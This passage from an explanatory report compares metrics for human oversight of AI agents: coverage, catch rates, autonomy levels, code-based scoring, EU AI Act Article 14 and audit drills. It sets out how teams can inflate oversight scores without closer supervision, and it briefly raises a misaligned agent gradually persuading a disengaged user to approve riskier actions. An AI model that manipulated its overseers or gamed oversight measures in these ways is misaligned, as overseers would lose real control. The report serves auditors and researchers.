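|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per checkpoint | 3 | 50 | 100 | A, B, C |
| Minutes per checkpoint | 1.5 | 15 | 10 | A, C, B |
| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | A, B, C |
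| Coverage | 50% | 100% | 0% | B, A, C |
| Attention per action | 1.7 s | 3.4 s | 1.2 s | B, A, C |
| Actions per intervention | 120 | 150 | 300 | A, B, C |

### Why the rankings reverse

A has the best score on all three metrics that divide by the number of checkpoints, but only because it has so many. Of its 40 prompts, 38 are about actions that could do little harm. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) compares a system that sends its human reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and expects most people to call the second safer. The same intuition makes A look safer than B.

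B leads on coverage because four of its six checkpoints are on consequential operations, compared with two of A's 40. B also leads on attention per action, by a factor of two, but the difference is much larger on consequential operations. A's user spends most of their attention on actions that hardly need it, and only ten seconds in total on the four consequential operations, or 2.5 seconds each. B's user spends 60 seconds on each.

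C scores better than B only on time-based metrics, and only because its agent is faster. Minutes per checkpoint equals actions per checkpoint divided by actions per minute. B's agent takes 3.3 actions a minute and C's takes ten, so B gets 50/3.3 = 15 minutes per checkpoint and C gets 100/10 = 10. At B's pace, C's agent would need 90 minutes for the job, or 30 minutes per checkpoint. Measuring attention per minute of agent work also favors C, which gets 12 seconds to B's 11 or so, although B's user spends almost three times as long on the work.

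A and B score nearly the same on actions per intervention, and the counts are too small to support any ranking. One more intervention in A would halve its score to 60. A low score also doesn't clearly mean closer oversight.

### If all four operations were harmful

Expected catches combine coverage with the catch rate. Suppose that all four operations would do harm in each workflow. For A, a reasonable starting point is 13.6%, the overall rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. For B, the 17% from early in their sessions fits better, because B's user sees only four prompts:

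| Workflow | Calculation | Expected catches out of four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 50% × 13.6% | 0.27 |
| B | 4 × 100% × 17% | 0.68 |
| C | No decisions before the operations run | 0 |

B catches 2.5 times as many harmful operations as A because its coverage is twice as high and its catch rate is 1.25 times as high. If A's user deleted the allow-rule and the catch rate stayed the same, A would catch 0.54, but the user would get two more prompts.

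Both rates come from tests in which each tester saw one planted command in a throwaway environment, while these users face four harmful operations in their own shop. A user who catches the first would probably check the rest more carefully or stop the agent. The testers also may not have spent close to the 60 seconds that B's user spends on each prompt.

B's rate could be much higher. At 50%, B would catch two of the four operations, more than seven times as many as A. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests that 50% is possible when a prompt gives people enough to go on. Its 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe:

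| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| Also the exact tool, file and recipient | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

The extra facts matter because a harmful request can look harmless on its own. In one of the study's examples, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it built the report from raw invoice rows that the user had said not to share. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from reorganizing it could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each screen. People who expect half of all requests to be unsafe are probably more suspicious than a shop employee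 on an ordinary day, so 76% is optimistic for B.

B's lead over A doesn't depend on these high rates. A's expected catches would match B's only if B's catch rate fell to 6.8%, close to what Anthropic's testers managed after 50 or more prompts. B's user would have to be about that inattentive at the first prompt.

C's score of zero counts only what people stop in advance. Someone who reads the log might still reverse the database change, though not the email. An automated check could also make C safer than either of the other workflows. If Claude Code's auto mode reviewed C's four operations and blocked 89% of them, as it did with the testers' dangerous commands, it would stop about 3.6 with no human checkpoints. At the 19% it blocked in the AmPermBench test, it would stop about 0.8.

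### A real comparison of three designs

Yan's study of people supervising a simulated assistant is a rough real-world counterpart. One group approved every action, and another set their own rules. For a third group, a model had allowed eight of the 18 actions in advance and left the other ten to the person.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions that raised a prompt | Overreaching actions blocked |
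|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 100% | 60% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 100% | 54% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 81% | 40% |

In Yan's study, the design with the most prompts blocked the most overreaching actions, the opposite of the result for A and B. But that design asked about every action, including every overreaching one, while A's allow-rule exempts two of its four consequential operations. A's weakness is therefore due at least as much to the missing prompts as to the 38 trivial ones.

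The model's screening removed eight prompts per person without reducing coverage of overreach. The six-point drop in the share blocked is small enough to be chance. People with their own rules saw almost as few prompts, but refused only a third of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The two groups would look similar if compared only by number of prompts, even though their results were quite different.

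### Recounting without the log inspections

Without the three log inspections, C has no checkpoints. Its coverage is still 0%, but its actions, minutes and consequential operations per checkpoint become undefined because the formulas divide by zero. With the inspections, the three workflows together have 720 actions and 49 checkpoints, or 14.7 actions per checkpoint. Removing the inspections raises this to 15.7, correctly showing less supervision. But if a company's software discards workflows with undefined values, it also drops the 300 actions of C, the least supervised workflow, and the figure falls to 9.1, wrongly suggesting that supervision has increased.

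Reporting density instead of gaps avoids the problem, since zero checkpoints divided by 300 actions is just zero.

A strict count also excludes B's diff review, because the new code is already live by the time the user reads it. That leaves B with five checkpoints:

| Metric, strict count | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per checkpoint | 3 | 60 | Undefined |
| Minutes per checkpoint | 1.5 | 18 | Undefined |
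| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 0.1 | 0.8 | Undefined |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Attention per action at checkpoints | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | 0 s |

C no longer ranks ahead of B on the time-based metric, but A now leads B on attention per action, because the diff review took 10 of the 17 minutes that B's user spent. Only coverage gives the same values in both counts, because it doesn't depend on how many other events someone calls a checkpoint.

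### How to improve each score without improving oversight

A team can improve any of these scores without supervising its agent more closely, and often without meaning to:

| Change | Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| B splits its plan approval into 35 approvals of single steps | Consequential operations per checkpoint | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| C's agent packs its 300 calls into 15 scripts | Actions per checkpoint | 100 | 5 |
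| The same change | Attention per action | 1.2 s | 24 s |
| B switches to a model 14 times as fast | Minutes per checkpoint | 15 | 1.1 |
| A takes the two unprompted operations off its list | Coverage | 50% | 100% |
| C adds a prompt for each of the four operations, and its user approves each within a second | Coverage | 0% | 100% |

If B's software split the plan into one prompt per step, its user could spend the same 180 seconds reviewing it, about five seconds a step, and B would match A's score. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* treats what people approve, how finely the software divides it and what triggers the request as design choices, so the number of prompts is partly a product decision. Counting saved rules as approvals can also inflate the score. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user clicks "don't ask again" for a line that combines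 several commands, the software can save up to five separate rules, so a researcher could count one decision as five approvals.

Batching commands changes the number of actions counted. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets the model write one script to look up the expenses of 20 employees instead of making 20 round trips. Teams use it to save time and tokens. Each lookup still appears in the records with a label identifying its script, so a careful researcher can recover all 20. An ordinary shell script usually leaves only one entry, however many commands it runs.

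OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times its standard speed. At 14 times the speed, B would average 1.1 minutes per checkpoint, compared with A's 1.5, without adding a checkpoint. The 1.1 figure in the table assumes that all of B's 90 minutes are model time. If tools take up 30 of those minutes, B's average would only fall to 5.7 minutes per checkpoint.

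**Relabelling operations.** A's user would reach 100% coverage without approving anything new if the shop classified deployments and database changes as routine, which it might sincerely believe they are. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing different kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer flagged 38 actions as needing attention and the cautious one flagged 80. A person who decided on only the pragmatic reviewer's 38 would have 100% coverage by that list but at most 48% by the cautious one. Real reviewers may disagree more or less than simulated ones, but a company that can choose between such lists after seeing its results can pick the one that gives it a higher score.

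C's four new prompts count toward coverage because they give the user a chance to refuse, but in practice the user glances at the button and approves instantly. Users can do this without bad faith, since the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

### The smallest set that exposes all five

Two figures are enough to expose these changes:

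| Figure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential operations decided before they ran, out of those attempted | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Catch rate for those decisions, from planted errors | 13.6% (assumed) | 17% (assumed) | Nothing to test |

Besides fixing and publishing its list in advance, the company has to count operations by their effects. A script that deploys code and refunds customers counts as two operations, however many commands it uses. Splitting the plan approval, batching commands or speeding up the model then doesn't change the count. If the company relabels operations, A's score changes from 2 of 4 to 2 of 2, and anyone can see that the total has shrunk, which they couldn't see from a percentage alone.

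Instant approvals would improve the count, but they would also show up as a low catch rate, because someone who approves everything within a second will approve the planted errors too.

Measuring decision time would also expose one-second approvals, but it can't replace the test. In Yan's study, people whose prompts a model had screened spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, while those who approved every action spent about eight, yet the first group blocked no more overreach. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also argues for testing how well oversight works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also proposes measuring the quality of interventions, the time and mental effort they take, and how well people recover from failures. A company needs that detail to improve its checkpoints, but an outsider can detect the five changes without it.

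The two figures don't cover operations that aren't on the list. A company that worries about those should also report the longest stretch of agent work without a blocking checkpoint, in both tool calls and minutes. Batching reduces the calls and a faster model reduces the minutes, so a large drop in only one is a reason to check what changed. For C, the longest stretch is the whole run, which is 300 calls and 30 minutes.

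## How autonomy scales, standards and laws describe human oversight

Measuring coverage and catch rates requires records of an agent at work. Many researchers and lawmakers instead describe oversight by the role a person has, what the software permits, or whether anyone is in a position to step in. These descriptions can apply to an agent that has never run, but they don't show what people do once it is running.

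### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. For agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which a designer means an agent to operate without its user, and each level gives the user a role:

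| Level | User's role | How the agent works | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request; may suggest actions but waits for approval | Plan and direct everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, divide up tasks, take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause the agent, comment, request changes |
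| L4 | Approver | Makes the decisions; stops only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a sign-off | Choose in advance what needs approval; say yes or no |
| L5 | Observer | Never asks | Read the logs or shut everything down |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one model that has the same tools and research assignment at every level. Before writing the final report, the L3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while the L4 agent picks a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision because the model's abilities are the same in both cases.

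An autonomy level describes what a user was able to do, which a log often can't show. If a run contains no human input, its log may look the same whether the user could have rewritten the plan at any point or could only shut the agent off.

But a level doesn't show whether anyone used those options. A user who approves every request within a second is still classed as an L4 approver. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem, along with the risk that a misaligned agent gradually persuades a disengaged user to approve riskier actions. A level also indicates little about how many decisions reach a person. Two agents that make the same payments can both be L4 even if one asks for approval above $100 and the other only above $1,000.

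Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI, so their autonomy levels don't require a human. A subagent that acts only on its parent agent's command is L1, the least autonomous level, even if no person sees any of its work.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the levels to decide where a workflow's checkpoints go and who is accountable for its decisions. It rates what an agent can do on a separate scale, which includes how reversible the agent's actions are, because an approval prompt doesn't make an action easier to undo. Two L4 agents can therefore pose very different risks if one can only draft messages and the other can send them.

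### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues suggest that a third party, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it interacts with users, and the third party would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. For instance, an agent that gains access to a database encounters new situations where it should ask for approval.

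A proposed assisted evaluation sets an agent's level by how much help it needs to reach a chosen success rate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as L5 if it reaches that rate. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent succeeds.

This procedure does not fit well with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. A more capable model would need less help and so receive a higher autonomy level, even if its developer had changed nothing about when it asks. The procedure could also rate a reckless agent as closely supervised. If an agent deletes files without asking but needs advice to finish its tasks, it might be rated L3, although its user has no chance to stop a deletion. Recording which actions the agent takes without asking would be more useful for oversight.

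### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, avoid running the agent at all. They read its orchestration code, the software that passes messages between the model, its tools and its user, and score it on five attributes. Actions and environment determine the agent's potential impact, and the other three describe oversight. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents:

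| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No limit on interactions | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
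| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much the raters agreed. A value of 1 means they always agreed, and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance. They agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

Five of the ten applications scored at the highest level for actions, environment and human involvement. These five could run any code on the local machine without ever consulting a user. A log from an uneventful month wouldn't show this, because it records only what an agent did. However, some of the five are platforms for building other agents, so an agent built on them may have tighter settings.

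In their code, most developers using AutoGen kept its default setup for human oversight, so whoever chooses a framework's defaults influences oversight in many products.

The human-in-the-loop score has several weaknesses. It depends mainly on one setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step, which earns the lowest autonomy score. But if the developer has also configured an automatic reply, the agent can continue after a delay when nobody answers, so reading the code can't establish whether anyone is there to respond.

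Systems with several agents are harder still to score. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each combine one subagent that involves a human with others that work without one. Under the published scoring rules, both should receive a middle score. Yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score and GraphRAG the lowest, perhaps because the human is only a fallback in Dream Team but the main source of input in GraphRAG.

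Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on the kind of action that requires approval, and coverage adds this information. Feng and colleagues object that code inspection misses how users and agents interact, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Code inspection is still an easy way to find agents that never ask a human for approval.

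### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets them be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

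- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 doesn't state or imply how often people must check a system. It sets no number of approvals, maximum interval between checks or share of actions that people must see. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so a more autonomous system needs stronger measures, but these could be better monitoring tools rather than more frequent approvals. The article's list arguably implies, but doesn't state, that a person must decide on irreversible actions in advance, because nobody can override or reverse an email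 that a customer has already read.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requires 100% coverage, with at least two checkpoints for each decision. The requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

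Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, it takes effect on December 2, 2027 for systems whose use makes them high-risk. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late, according to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Providers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management, so a later one could still set numerical requirements for oversight.

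The scope is also narrow. A coding agent that fixes failing tests is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sifts job applications is. A company can't avoid the rules by having a person approve the agent's choices. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

When a standard or law sets no numeric threshold for human oversight, someone has to decide what counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether the person responsible for pressing it would notice a problem.

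### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to describing where checkpoints should go. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on this research agenda for AI safety, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, none of them legally binding. The principle on human oversight is based on the view that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. They should instead make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Operators can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

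These decisions can take the form of approvals, live monitoring, batch reviews of actions, or AI-assisted oversight. Two companies could follow the same principle with very different coverage, because a batch review after the actions have run can't stop any of them.

The principle doesn't define how much reliability is enough. If reviewers carefully check 300 of an agent's payments and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a year could still get 100 wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 checked payments without an error.

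These checks have to continue on a random sample after the company relaxes approvals, or nobody would notice if the agent got worse. A new model or tool would weaken the old evidence, just as it could invalidate one of Feng and colleagues' certificates.

### Should the law require approvals?

The strongest case for mandatory approvals is that an outsider can check them. A regulator can take a company's list of payments and look for a named person's decision before each one, without relying on the company's assessment of its own oversight. If a payment turns out to be wrong, the record also shows who approved it, so the user, the developer and the employer can't simply blame one another. A blocking checkpoint also works when nobody is watching, because the agent waits until someone responds.

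Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it is too early to mandate particular ways of interacting with agents. It said requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* adds that approving a plan lets users judge the overall strategy, which is usually where they most want a say.

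Anthropic's later experiment strengthens this argument, because auto mode stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. A law that let human approval replace an automated check would have kept the weaker safeguard. A law could require both, but approval fatigue would still limit how much the human check added.

However, the friction argument is much weaker against a rule that covers only high-risk actions. In Anthropic's API data, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, if an agent made 500 calls, a rule for every action would trigger 500 prompts, while a rule for irreversible actions would trigger about four, which is unlikely to wear anyone out.

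Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, users may move from approving to monitoring more slowly or in a different way. Data from programmers are therefore a weak basis for rules about medicine or finance. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because it sells agents and fewer mandatory prompts would make them more convenient. However, it does not reject all mandates, since it expects the science of measuring agents to mature.

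The argument about responsibility also has a weakness, because people can be made responsible for preventing harm without being given the means to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that such poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. An employee who must approve 500 commands a day mostly serves as someone to blame. A fair mandate would also have to guarantee employees the time and information they need to make a real decision.

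### Testing whether people can intervene

The ability to intervene is harder to audit than a count of approvals, but it is possible to test. An intervention comes in time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here t_notice is how long a person takes to notice the problem, t_stop is how long they then need to stop the agent, and t_harm is how long serious harm takes to occur. All three depend on the situation, so an auditor would have to run drills. Suppose an agent in one drill starts issuing a wrong refund every ten seconds. If the overseer notices after four minutes and needs another 30 seconds to stop the agent, 27 refunds have gone out. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the refunds.

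When an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, t_harm is close to zero, so monitoring can't prevent the harm in time. Anthropic's test, applied strictly, therefore also requires a check before such actions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a person must do the check or a classifier can.

Each rule needs a different metric:

| Rule | Metric | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
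| A person approves every action | Share of all actions on which a person decided first | Complete logs, including subagents and the commands inside scripts |
| A person approves every high-risk action | Coverage and catch rate | A list of actions the company can't edit, and planted errors |
| People can monitor and intervene | Share of drills in which a person prevents serious harm | Unannounced drills at ordinary working times |
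| Approvals relax as the agent proves reliable | Error rate for each type of action, with its margin of error | Independent checks of a random sample, before and after the change |

A regulator can check compliance from logs alone only if the rule requires approval of every action, and even then it can't tell from them whether anyone read the approval prompts. Drills test more of what matters, but an overseer who expects one may be unusually alert. A regulator that adopted Anthropic's test would therefore need the power to run drills without warning, or at least to choose their timing.
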